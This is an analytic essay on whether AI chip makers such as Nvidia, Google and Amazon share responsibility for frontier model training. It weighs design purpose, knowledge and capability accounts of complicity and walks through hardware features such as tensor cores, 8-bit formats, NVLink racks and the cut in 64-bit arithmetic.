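|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | 2020 | "keep pushing the price performance on machine learning training" | VentureBeat |
| Amazon Trainium2, announced | 2023 | "training foundation models faster and at a lower cost" | Amazon |
| Amazon Trainium2, on sale | 2024 | "fastest training and inference on AWS for the world's largest models" | Amazon |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | "train larger models faster and serve inference at scale" | Amazon |
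| Google Ironwood | 2025 | "large-scale training, reasoning, and inference" | Google Cloud |
| Google TPU 8t | 2026 | "reduce the frontier model development cycle from months to weeks" | Vahdat |
| Google TPU 8i | 2026 | "serve the most latency-sensitive inference workloads" | Vahdat |
| Google TPU 8tx | 2026 | "optimized for secure and confidential inference" | Google Cloud |
| Google TPU 8i Max | 2026 | "massive context windows and the highest compute density per rack" | Google Cloud |
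| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | Up to 4 times the A100's speed in training GPT-3, 30 times in inference and 7 times in scientific computing | Nvidia |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 30 times the H100's speed in language model inference and 4 times in training | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, as Amazon offers it | 2026 | 2.5 times the GB300's performance in inference and nearly 2 times in training | Haranas |

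Advertising is weaker evidence of purpose than design is, because a company can change its advertising without changing the product. The current AWS product page promotes Trainium3 for "the best token economics" in agents, reasoning and video generation, which means cheap output from trained models. AWS's 2025 launch notice was titled *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*. The chip's purpose had not changed, but Amazon had probably noticed that customers were spending more on inference.

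Amazon has likewise extended the name Trainium to a system built for running models rather than training them, so the name is no longer a reliable guide to the hardware's purpose. Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Trainium3SR pairs the Trainium3 chip with a second chip that holds its memory on board. Trainium3 reads the user's prompt, and the second chip generates the answer. Ergo produces 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system.

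Critics who treat advertising as evidence of a chip's purpose also have to count recent advertisements, which mostly concern inference and agents. Nvidia's figures never gave them much support, since even for the H100 the largest gain it claimed was in inference. Critics could respond that inference is no safer, because people can misuse a finished model and developers use inference in post-training. That may be true, but it is a different objection from the one that these chips are built for training.

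Advertising shows which customers a supplier is trying to attract. A company that offers hardware "purpose-built for frontier-model training" is inviting frontier developers to buy it and can't later claim to be surprised by their plans. This holds even if the marketing department wrote that phrase long after the engineers had finished the design.

Suppliers are also still designing chips for training. Amazon's Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will link up to 1,152 chips, compared with 144 for Trainium3. 智东西 reports that the larger group will support bigger training runs and that Amazon is adding spare components so that long runs can continue when parts fail. Amazon introduced the chip at a conference largely about agents, but explained the design by noting that the computation needed for pre-training had grown more than fourfold a year.

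## The view that design purpose is the wrong test

Suppliers and critics disagree about the purpose of AI chips, but both assume that the purpose matters. The shopkeeper who knowingly sold a knife to a would-be attacker is a reason to doubt this, because she seems partly responsible even though she didn't design the knife. Perhaps a chip supplier's responsibility doesn't depend on design either.

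This view has two versions. On the knowledge view, a supplier that knows what a buyer will do with a product contributes to that use, regardless of what the supplier designed the product for. On the capability view, any added computing power helps the buyer train a stronger model, so the type of chip does not matter.

### Knowledge

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, defend a version of the knowledge view. They say a person is complicit in someone else's wrong if she voluntarily contributes to it and knows or ought to know both that she is contributing and that the other person is doing wrong. She need not want the wrong to happen.

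Lepora and Goodin give the example of a woman who wants to drug her husband so that she can cheat on him, and who offers a doctor a huge sum for the prescription. The doctor knows her plan and cares only about the money. He would be delighted if she lost the prescription on the way home and had to buy another. Lepora and Goodin hold that he is still complicit. A chip supplier that wants only to be paid is in much the same position if its customer is doing something wrong.

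Being complicit in this sense means having "a case to answer", and the answer may be a good one. An aid worker who feeds refugees may know that some of the food will reach a militia and be right to go ahead anyway. How much blame a person deserves depends, for Lepora and Goodin, on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her contribution, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary that applies the book to people who work in technology, gives this as a formula:

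blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A supplier that shares none of its customer's purpose scores zero on the second term but can still score high on the first. Purpose therefore affects how much blame a supplier deserves, but a supplier can deserve blame without sharing the customer's purpose.

In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz instead argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it, even if they make no difference to the outcome. He holds every airman who took part in the firebombing of Dresden accountable, although the city would have burned without any one of them. But he does require an intention to take part, which he defines, in a passage quoted in Lawson's *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (2011), as an intention to do one's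 part of a collective act.

Another of Kutz's chapters, *Acting Together*, opens with a bank robbery. The driver knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank. A gun dealer should have checked the buyer's police record before selling the robbers a shotgun, but didn't. By Kutz's definition, the driver takes part in the robbery and the dealer apparently doesn't, because he intended only to sell a gun. Lepora and Goodin's test might still cover the dealer if a check would have shown him what the gun was for.

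*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes a case from Kutz that is harder for suppliers. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer products. Kutz counts him as complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. The modules' harmless uses don't excuse him. However, the engineer works inside the organization that makes the mines, while a chip supplier and an AI lab are usually separate companies.

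Suppliers differ in how separate they are from the labs they supply. Jensen Huang told Patel that Nvidia gives American labs the first chance to buy its newest chips, and that if they don't have enough money, "we even invest in them". As an investor, Nvidia profits when the lab succeeds, and it also assigns engineers to help its AI customers. This looks more like taking part than the gun dealer's sale does. Kutz's principle is harder to apply to a supplier that merely fills orders, unless one loosens it, as Lawson does, so that knowing participation is enough. Lepora and Goodin think that Kutz overlooks the difference between participating in a project and contributing to it from outside. A neutral country that lends warships to a country at war contributes to the war effort without joining it.

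Critics of frontier training still have to show that the supplier knows its customer is doing wrong, not just that it knows the customer will train a large model. Huang, who dismisses the danger, presumably sees nothing wrong with training one. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether he could and should have known better, but experts disagree about the danger, so he can't simply look up whether it is real. If frontier training is reckless, though, critics don't need to show that the supplier foresaw a particular disaster, because recklessly risking other people's lives is wrong even if nobody is harmed.

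### Capability

The capability view doesn't depend on what the supplier knows. Patel put it to Huang in their April 2026 interview, though he said he was playing devil's advocate and hadn't made up his mind. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and was holding it back while companies fixed them. Patel argued that with more chips, Chinese labs could train such a model sooner and run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand. He denied that there was a threshold below which chips were harmless, saying that "any marginal compute is helpful."

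In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Patel repeated the comparison to Huang, in a version where the seller boasts that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang called this "lunacy". Patel then compared the chips to enriched uranium, which has both good and bad uses but which the United States would still not send to a rival. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and said that China could make the chips itself.

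For anyone who thinks that design purpose is irrelevant, enriched uranium is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, since nobody designs a warhead for general use. Most power reactors use uranium that contains about 3% to 5% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. A government can measure how enriched uranium is without asking why anyone produced it. Export rules that limit a chip's performance work similarly.

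Both comparisons are about exports to a rival state, not frontier training itself. Amodei runs a frontier lab whose models use chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so he can't mean that selling chips to any such lab is like selling nuclear weapons. Patel said it was good that American companies had reached Mythos's abilities first, and he gave Nvidia some of the credit. Both men object to certain actors having the computing power. A critic who uses the argument against frontier training in general has to add that no lab can be trusted with that power.

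### Two chips of equal speed

Suppose one company develops a chip for video games and another develops a chip for training large models. The two chips happen to be equally fast at training, including the time spent exchanging data, and each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A lab that has announced plans for a frontier model buys 50,000 of each and runs them all for 100 days. Each company's chips contribute about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate of the total used to train Grok 4.

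The table shows whether, under each view, the chip's maker shares responsibility if training this model is wrong. It covers two cases: the maker sells to the lab directly, or the lab buys through a reseller without the maker's knowledge.

| | Design purpose | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games chip, sold directly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training chip, sold directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
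| Games chip, through a reseller | No | Only if the maker should have known | Yes |
| Training chip, through a reseller | Yes | Only if the maker should have known | Yes |

The direct sales are the best argument against relying on design purpose alone. Both companies read the same announcement and sold the lab the same amount of computing power. The finished model is just as dangerous whichever chips trained it. It would be strange if the games company bore none of the responsibility for filling half the order because its engineers had designed the chips for games.

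The reseller cases are awkward for the capability view. If the games company sold its chips to an ordinary distributor and had no reason to suspect they were going to a lab, it is hard to see what the company did wrong, though a government might still want to restrict the chip. The capability view therefore seems better suited to deciding which products to control than whom to blame.

### Memory chips and electricity

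Huang replied to Patel that one could just as well say the same of microprocessors, DRAM (the working memory in nearly every computer) or electricity, which raises a more general objection. If a data center is short of power, a company that supplies 10% more electricity lets the lab run roughly 10% more chips, so it adds computing power just as a chip supplier does. The people who install the cooling system's pipes also add computing power. Earlier in the interview, Huang had named plumbers and electricians as the hardest bottleneck in the industry's growth, yet hardly anyone thinks a plumber shares responsibility for an AI catastrophe.

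This is a strong objection to the capability view, and it also applies to the knowledge view. A power company that connects a huge new data center usually knows what the building is for, and the plumber may know too.

Patel replied that the United States already controls exports of technology for making the most advanced DRAM. That is a fair answer about DRAM, though a law can also be too broad. It doesn't address the case of electricity, so a defender of either view still needs to explain how a chip supplier differs from a power company.

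The most obvious possibility is that the chip supplier contributes more. Lepora and Goodin measure contribution partly by centrality, which is the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. If a lab has a 70% chance of training its model on one supplier's chips, a 20% chance of using a second supplier's and a 10% chance of using a third's, the first supplier's centrality is 0.7. If only one company can supply the data center with power, that company's centrality is 1.

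Their other measures don't clearly support the distinction, because overall they make the power company look at least as bad as the chip supplier. A contribution counts for more if few choices and chance events separate it from the wrong. This points toward the power company, whose power flows during the training run, while the supplier may have sold the chips a year earlier. A contribution also counts for more if it can't be reversed. This points toward the chip supplier, because a power company can cut off a customer but a supplier can't take back chips it has sold.

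Perhaps the better test is whether the lab could have got the same thing elsewhere. Huang relied heavily on this argument when discussing China. He said that Huawei had shipped millions of AI chips and that Chinese companies could make up for slower chips by using twice as many. Patel answered that Huawei's 910C had only a third to half the performance of Nvidia's H200, that China could not make enough of them, and that Chinese founders complained of a shortage of computing power. If Patel is right, each chip Nvidia sells in China adds to the country's supply and doesn't just replace a Chinese chip.

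A supplier contributes less when the buyer has substitutes, but that is a poor excuse. In the two-chip example, each company could say that the lab would otherwise have bought all its chips from the other. If that excused them both, the lab would have 100,000 chips and nobody would be responsible for supplying them. Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad whose four bullets strike the victim's heart at the same moment. No marksman made a difference, but each would have if the other guns had jammed, and Lepora and Goodin think that is enough to make each responsible. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, goes further and argues that an accomplice's help need not have any effect. He would count someone who hands a killer a spare rifle as an accomplice, even if the first rifle works.

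Ease of substitution doesn't distinguish chips from electricity either. A lab can replace one power station's output with another's, but it can't train a model without electricity. Huang also said that the United States is short of energy, not chip designs, and that this limits how many chips Nvidia can sell there. If so, an American power company may add more to frontier training than another chip supplier would.

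### How specific the input is

A better answer is that electricity is useful for almost everything, while a linked group of 9,600 training chips has few uses. Hajdin (2024), in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, applies the legal term "neutral business assistance" to ordinary-looking trade that contributes to a crime, such as selling generic goods like computer technology legally and at market rates. A machine that a supplier has built around one customer's project is not generic in the way that household electricity and laptops clearly are.

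This also weakens Huang's DRAM example. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM that manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. Huang told Patel that this memory was "rather specialty" for a long time. He also said that years earlier he had told the memory maker Micron how much of it AI would need, and that Micron then invested heavily. Micron's high-bandwidth memory is a more specific contribution to AI than the DRAM in a laptop. A power station that a company builds solely to run one lab's training site would also be a specific contribution, even though its electricity is the same as anyone else's.

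To find out how specific a chip is to frontier training, we have to look at its design, including what it does well, what it does badly and what its designers gave up. The share of a product's sales that goes to frontier training can't replace this, because a new product has no sales, suppliers rarely publish such figures, and sales can mislead, as with the truck that mining companies happened to buy.

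Lepora and Goodin's framework allows for this, because it distinguishes people who adapt their actions to a wrongdoer's plan from people who merely do what the plan requires of them. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who customize and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime to track innocent people. The researcher contributes to later harms, perhaps blamelessly, while the consultants are full partners in the wrong. Google's decision to base the bandwidth of its Virgo network on the needs of trillion-parameter training falls between the two, because Google was fitting the machine to a kind of job, but not necessarily to any particular customer's.

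In the two-chip example, the company that developed the training chip bears more responsibility than the games company, although they sold the same computing power to the same lab. The games company is still responsible for a sale it makes knowing how the chips will be used. The difference is greatest when the chips pass through a reseller. A games company can reasonably expect most of its chips to end up in games, but a company that has spent years designing a chip for training large models should expect someone to use it for that, even if it never learns the buyer's name.

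## What each hardware feature does and which uses need it

How specific a chip is to frontier training depends on what its circuits do. Each circuit takes up area that the designers could have used for something else, so a feature that only one use needs is good evidence that they had that use in mind. Nvidia is the most useful supplier to examine because it has published details of each generation and, unlike Google, claims that its chips are for much more than neural networks.

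### Tensor cores

Before 2017 Nvidia's GPUs multiplied matrices with the same circuits they used for everything else, one pair of numbers per circuit at a time. The V100, which came out that year, added tensor cores. A tensor core takes whole matrices with four rows and four columns and computes

D = A × B + C

Each number in D is a sum of four products plus the matching number in C. If the first row of A is (1, 2, 0, 3), the first column of B is (2, 1, 5, 1) and the first number in C is 10, then the first number in D is 2 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 10 = 17. D has 16 numbers, so computing them all takes 64 multiplications, and a tensor core does 64 in every tick of the chip's clock.

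Adding C lets the chip build up large products from small ones. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each four-by-four block of the output is the sum of 1,024 small products, so the tensor core uses each D as the next C. A and B hold 16-bit numbers, but the running total can have 32 bits. If the total were in the usual 16-bit format, a long sum of small numbers would stop growing, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048.

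Nvidia's V100 white paper (2017) gives the chip's peak speed as 125 trillion operations a second on tensor cores and 15.7 trillion on its ordinary 32-bit circuits, an eightfold difference. Part of the difference comes from the tensor cores' use of shorter, 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also claims a 12-fold gain for training over the previous chip, the P100, but that compares the V100's 16-bit tensor cores with the P100's 32-bit arithmetic. The gain over the P100's 16-bit arithmetic is sixfold.

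Nvidia writes that it designed tensor cores "specifically for deep learning", and both training and inference need them. Nvidia added them to the V100 without making the chip worse at scientific work. The V100 is a third larger than the P100, and its 64-bit speed, which matters for simulations, is 7.8 trillion operations a second, up from the P100's 5.3 trillion.

Scientists also use tensor cores. Many simulations require solving thousands of linear equations at once, and a computer can find a rough answer quickly and then correct it. To solve 3*x* = 10, for example, it might start with 3.3. That gives 9.9, which is 0.1 too low, so it roughly solves 3*d* = 0.1 and adds the result, 0.033. Each round adds more correct digits, and only calculating the error needs high precision. In 2018 Azzam Haidar and colleagues used the V100's tensor cores this way to solve large systems of equations up to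 four times as fast as with 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

Nvidia's next chip, the A100, had tensor cores that could also multiply 64-bit numbers, at twice the speed of its ordinary circuits. Neural networks don't need 64-bit precision, so Nvidia must have added this for scientific computing, which means it was still designing circuits for both uses in 2020.

### Eight-bit numbers and the Transformer Engine

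Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has a Transformer Engine that runs parts of these networks on 8-bit numbers. These take up half as much memory as 16-bit numbers, and the tensor cores process them twice as fast, but eight bits can represent at most 256 different values.

The H100 has two 8-bit formats. Both work like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the digits. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three digit bits, so its values are closer together. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two digit bits, which gives it a wider range. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, recommends a different use for each format.

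| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next values above 1 | 1.125, 1.25, 1.375 | 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 |
| Largest value | 448 | 57,344 |
| Smallest value above zero | About 0.002 | About 0.000015 |
| Recommended for | Parameters and the outputs of layers | Gradients |

Gradients are the numbers that training computes to decide how to change each parameter.

Many numbers in a network fall outside these ranges, so the program multiplies them by a scaling factor before converting them and divides by it afterward. It chooses the factor so that the largest number in a table lands near the top of the range. For example, if the largest number in one table is 3,000 and in another is 0.0008, E4M3 would overflow on the first and round the second to zero. Multiplying them by 1/8 and 524,288 gives 375 and about 419, which both fit. Both factors are powers of two, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

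| True value | In E4M3 without scaling | Scaling factor | Stored value | Value after undoing the scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 448 | 1/8 | 384 | 3,072 |
| 40 | 40 | 1/8 | 5 | 40 |
| 0.0008 | 0 | 524,288 | 416 | 0.000793 |
| 0.0003 | 0 | 524,288 | 160 | 0.000305 |

The errors are now below 3%, which a neural network can usually tolerate. Undoing the scaling takes little computation, because the chip does it once for each long sum rather than once for each product.

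A single factor doesn't suit every number, however. If the first table also contained 0.005, dividing by 8 would push it below the smallest value and turn it into zero, although E4M3 could have stored it approximately without scaling. The H100 therefore adjusts the factors during computation. Nvidia's *Hopper Architecture In-Depth* (2022) explains that at each layer the Transformer Engine collects statistics on the tensor cores' output and uses them to set the scaling factor. The engine also selects 8 or 16 bits based on which layer comes next and how much precision it needs. The 4-bit format Nvidia introduced with its Blackwell chips scales more finely, with a separate factor for every group of 16 numbers.

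Micikevicius and colleagues tested whether 8-bit numbers were accurate enough by rounding the inputs to each matrix multiplication to 8 bits and doing the arithmetic at higher precision. This method shows how rounding affects a model but not how much time 8-bit arithmetic saves. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Three-quarters of the way through training, a language model with 175 billion parameters scored 6.68 with 8-bit numbers and 6.65 with 16-bit numbers. A smaller model, trained with 16-bit numbers, scored 8.51 when run with 16-bit numbers, 8.41 with E4M3, an 8-bit floating-point format, and 10.29 with 8-bit whole numbers, which were then popular for inference.

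The 8-bit formats are therefore useful for both training and inference. Nvidia describes the Transformer Engine on the architecture's product page as "designed to accelerate the training of AI models", but its more technical article mentions both training and inference. E5M2 is the best evidence that the hardware was designed with training in mind. The format is recommended for gradients, which inference doesn't compute, so a designer who cared only about inference would have little reason to include it. But E5M2 support is a small feature, and Micikevicius and colleagues note that some networks can train with E4M3 alone.

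The H100 introduced the Transformer Engine, Nvidia's first hardware named after the transformer, but it also had new features for other fields. Nvidia added instructions for dynamic programming, a method that saves the answers to small subproblems and reuses them. Nvidia said these instructions would let the H100 compare gene sequences up to seven times as fast as the A100 could.

### Links between chips

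An ordinary computer connects its GPUs through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard slot for graphics cards and other devices. In 2016 Nvidia introduced its own faster link, NVLink. Training is one reason a customer might pay for it.

Suppose 72 chips train a model with 70 billion parameters. Each chip works through different examples and gets its own gradients, and the chips must add these up before anyone can update the model. A common method passes the numbers around a ring. Each chip cuts its list into 72 pieces. In 71 steps, the chips pass pieces to their neighbors and add them up, until each chip has the total for one piece. In another 71 steps they pass the totals around. The time is

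*T* = 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*/*B*

where *N* is the number of chips, *S* is the size of the gradients in bytes and *B* is the speed of each chip's link in one direction.

At two bytes each, 70 billion gradients take up 140 gigabytes, so each chip sends 2 × 71/72 × 140 ≈ 276 gigabytes. *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* lists that chip's link speeds as 1,800 gigabytes a second for NVLink and 256 for the latest PCIe. Both figures add the two directions together, so the speed in each direction is half as much.

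- NVLink: 276 / 900 ≈ 0.31 seconds
- PCIe: 276 / 128 ≈ 2.2 seconds

The chips repeat this exchange at every training step, but 2.2 seconds may be tolerable. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a step covers four million tokens and the chips reach 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the arithmetic takes about 12 seconds. The chips can also exchange some gradients while still computing others.

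Fast links matter more when a developer splits each layer across several chips, because the chips then have to combine results inside every layer. For example, the 72 chips could be divided into nine groups of eight, with each group sharing one copy of a model that has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Combining results four times per layer would take about 4.5 seconds per step over NVLink and 32 seconds over PCIe, so chips linked by PCIe would spend most of their time waiting.

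Inference needs fast links for the same reason. If eight chips share each layer of a model, they have to combine their results for every token they generate while a user waits. Scientific computing needs fast links too, though usually less. When each chip in a climate model handles a block of the atmosphere, the chips mostly exchange data from the cells at the edges of their blocks. A cube of a billion cells has about six million on its surface, or 0.6%. The main exception is the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves and needs data from every chip. Nvidia's performance projections for the H100 and its faster links included Fourier transforms on 256 GPUs and climate modeling on about 1,000.

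### The 72-GPU rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia had previously linked eight GPUs this way. Switches connect every GPU directly to every other, with a total bandwidth of 130 terabytes a second. On its product page, Nvidia describes the GPUs as acting like "a single, massive GPU".

Mixture-of-experts models benefit most from fast connections between chips. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. The experts sit on different chips, so the numbers representing each token have to travel to its experts' chips and back at every layer.

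If a layer with 288 experts is split across eight GPUs, each GPU has to store 36 experts and may need to read all of them from memory to generate the next token for many users. Across 72 GPUs, each GPU stores only four experts, so it reads less. Each expert also handles tokens from more users at once, so each read serves more tokens. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* attributes the rack's dominance in serving large mixture-of-experts models to the direct connections between all 72 GPUs.

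Training a mixture-of-experts model involves the same traffic, so the rack helps there too, but one rack handles a much smaller share of a training job than of an inference job. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a thirteenth of the rack's fast memory, so one rack can serve the whole model. By contrast, Nvidia's claim that the GB200 trains large models four times as fast as the H100 assumes a cluster of 456 racks, so each rack holds about 0.2% of the GPUs. Between racks, each GPU has a network connection of about 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 inside the rack. The rack would have been worth building for frontier training alone, but inference explains its size at least as well.

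The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs. Nvidia's data sheet for Vera Rubin (2026) lists 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, twice as much as Blackwell, although the current product page lists only 3. In a section headed "Built for Frontier MoE Pretraining" (MoE stands for mixture of experts), Nvidia writes that this work "demands a system engineered for it". The company projects that Rubin could train a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in one month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need.

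This is much plainer evidence of a training purpose than Nvidia's older advertising. Most of the claimed saving comes from Rubin's faster arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which runs at 35 quadrillion operations a second, compared with the GB200's 10 quadrillion. The data sheet lists that speed under "training" and a higher one, 50 quadrillion, under "inference". The inference figure is higher because it assumes the chip skips some of the arithmetic, not because the chip has separate circuits for the two jobs.

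Nvidia's racks for the Blackwell Ultra chip also steady their power draw by storing energy and, when needed, deliberately burning some. Nvidia says this helps during training. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together, pause together to exchange results, and start again, so their power draw rises and falls in step, which can strain a data center's electrical supply. An inference service needs this feature less because requests from thousands of users arrive at different moments, which evens out the power draw. A large simulation could have the same problem as a training run, but few customers run simulations on that scale.

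### The cut in 64-bit arithmetic

So far Nvidia had mostly added features for AI. With Blackwell Ultra, which followed Blackwell in 2025, it took away something that scientists needed.

Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers because small errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose part of the ocean is at 288 kelvins (about 15°C) and warms by 0.00001 kelvins at each step of a climate model. A 32-bit number near 288 can change only in jumps of about 0.00003, so the computer rounds each new temperature back to 288. After a million steps, the water should be 10 degrees warmer, but the model still has it at 288. A 64-bit number can change in jumps far smaller than 0.00001, so it can record the warming. Neural networks can do without that precision, as the 8-bit experiments showed.

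The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision and an E4M3 number has four, so by this rule a 64-bit multiplier takes up about 175 times as much area as an E4M3 one. Removing a few 64-bit multipliers therefore makes room for many low-precision ones.

The table shows how Nvidia used the space. One column gives the speed of the fastest native 64-bit circuits, and the next gives the speed of the fastest matrix arithmetic for AI, both in trillions of operations per second. The H100's 64-bit figure comes from *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, an essay on a forum for scientific programmers, and the other figures come from Nvidia.

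| Chip | Year | 64-bit speed | AI speed | AI speed divided by 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 (16-bit) | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 (16-bit) | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 2,000 (8-bit) | 30 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 40 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 250 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2025 | 1.4 | 15,000 (4-bit) | About 11,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 35,000 (4-bit) | About 1,060 |

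Part of the rise in the last column comes from the switch to shorter numbers. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to four explains a factor of about four, but it doesn't explain the drop from 40 to 1.4.

Blackwell Ultra is the clearest case of a trade-off because it has the same number of transistors as Blackwell, 208 billion, and is made with the same process. Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed by half, doubled the speed of the exponentials that attention requires, and cut the 64-bit speed by about 97%. It also cut the 8-bit integer speed from 4.5 quadrillion operations a second to about 0.3 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. That older format had been popular for inference, so Nvidia gave up speed that AI customers had used as well as speed that scientists need.

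With this cut, Nvidia gave up more for AI than in any of its other chips. That is the best evidence that it no longer designs all its data center GPUs for every use, but it seems to have made the cut mainly for inference, not training. Nvidia describes Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit format as suited to "low-precision AI inference", and the chip's speed on 8-bit floating-point numbers, which were more common in training, didn't change. Nvidia's page for the GB300 NVL72, the rack that uses these chips, calls it "purpose-built for test-time scaling inference and AI reasoning tasks". Test-time scaling means letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

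A low 64-bit speed doesn't by itself show that a chip was built for AI, because games don't need 64-bit precision any more than neural networks do. Nvidia's M40 ran at 0.21 trillion 64-bit operations a second, down from 1.7 trillion for the older K40, and it used the same GPU as some of Nvidia's gaming cards. With Blackwell Ultra, we can see the purpose from the features Nvidia added as well as those it removed.

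Nvidia doesn't seem to have given a reason for the cut. Its technical article on Blackwell Ultra compares the chip with its two predecessors on many specifications but omits 64-bit speed. Nvidia still intends to serve scientists, however. HSSL, a hardware reseller, quotes Nvidia's Dion Harris as saying the company is "definitely looking to bring some additional" 64-bit capability to future chips. Rubin restored most of the loss, but its 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second is below Blackwell's 40 trillion and about half of what the H100's tensor cores could do.

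### Emulating 64-bit results

Nvidia's main technical answer is that tensor cores can produce 64-bit results from numbers with fewer bits, using a technique called the Ozaki scheme. One version of the scheme uses remainders. Nvidia has added the technique to cuBLAS, its library for matrix arithmetic, and says the library can now multiply 64-bit matrices much faster on some Blackwell systems.

Suppose a machine can multiply only single-digit numbers and has to compute 12 × 17. It divides both numbers by 5 and keeps the remainders, 2 and 2, whose product is 4. Dividing by 7 instead gives remainders of 5 and 3. Their product is 15, which leaves 1 when divided by 7. Dividing by 9 gives 3 and 8, whose product is 24, which leaves 6. The answer to 12 × 17 is 204, the only number from 0 to 314 that leaves remainders of 4, 1 and 6 when divided by 5, 7 and 9.

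The scheme does this with whole matrices. It turns the 64-bit numbers into large integers, divides each by about a dozen divisors and keeps the remainders. It then multiplies the matrices of remainders on the tensor cores and reconstructs the answer.

Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, calculates that emulation could raise Blackwell Ultra's 64-bit speed from a native 1.3 trillion operations a second to about 135 trillion. Satoshi Matsuoka directs the supercomputing center of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, so he has good reason to care about 64-bit precision. His figures imply that each 64-bit multiplication takes 37 multiplications at 8 bits, but the chip is so fast at 8-bit arithmetic that emulation is still faster. For Rubin, he calculates a ceiling of 473 trillion operations a second, while Nvidia's data sheet gives 200 trillion for emulated matrix multiplication.

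These results come from a model of the hardware, not measurements, and they apply to work that consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Matsuoka finds two main exceptions. Multiplying large square matrices would reach only about half of Rubin's ceiling, because converting the numbers takes time. On Blackwell Ultra, a three-dimensional Fourier transform would take about five to seven times as long as the chip's memory speed alone would require, though it would still beat the native circuits. For now, some calculations on matrices that are mostly zeros would run better on the native circuits.

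Such calculations are common in simulations, and they show how severe the cut was. In one standard method, the computer updates each cell of a grid from its six neighbors and does only about half an operation per byte of data. Blackwell Ultra reads 8 terabytes a second, so it needs a 64-bit speed of about 4 trillion operations a second to keep up with its memory. It has about a third of that, so it is too slow even for work that memory speed normally limits. Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second, so it needs about 11 trillion operations a second, and it has 33 trillion.

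AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, is less convinced by emulation. Dataconomy reports that AMD's Nicholas Malaya considers it good for well-behaved problems, such as a standard supercomputer benchmark, but unreliable for some simulations of materials and combustion, where small errors grow. Malaya also said that emulation uses about twice as much memory for the matrices and doesn't fully follow the standard for 64-bit arithmetic, for example in distinguishing positive from negative zero. According to TechBriefly (2026), Nvidia's Dan Ernst conceded the gaps but replied that most scientists don't care about the sign of zero. AMD has a commercial reason to be skeptical, since it is designing its MI430X with more native 64-bit hardware. Even so, scientists would not need the extra memory or risk the loss of accuracy if the native circuits were still there.

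Emulation shows that chips like these can be useful for science, but not that Nvidia built Blackwell Ultra's tensor cores for physics. Scientists worked out how to do their calculations on circuits that Nvidia had built for neural networks, much as AI researchers once worked out how to train networks on gaming cards. The evidence that Nvidia designed the chip for science is somewhat stronger for Rubin, because Nvidia now lists emulated 64-bit speed as a specification and uses it to sell the chip.

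### Hardware for inference

A chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token, so the speed of its memory limits how fast it can answer a single user. With a model of 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, an H100 reading 3.35 terabytes a second can generate at most about 48 tokens a second. Blackwell Ultra, at 8 terabytes a second, could reach about 114. Faster memory also helps training and many simulations, so it isn't by itself a sign that a chip is meant for inference. But Nvidia increased Blackwell Ultra's memory capacity by half and promotes the extra capacity as a way to serve more users and longer texts.

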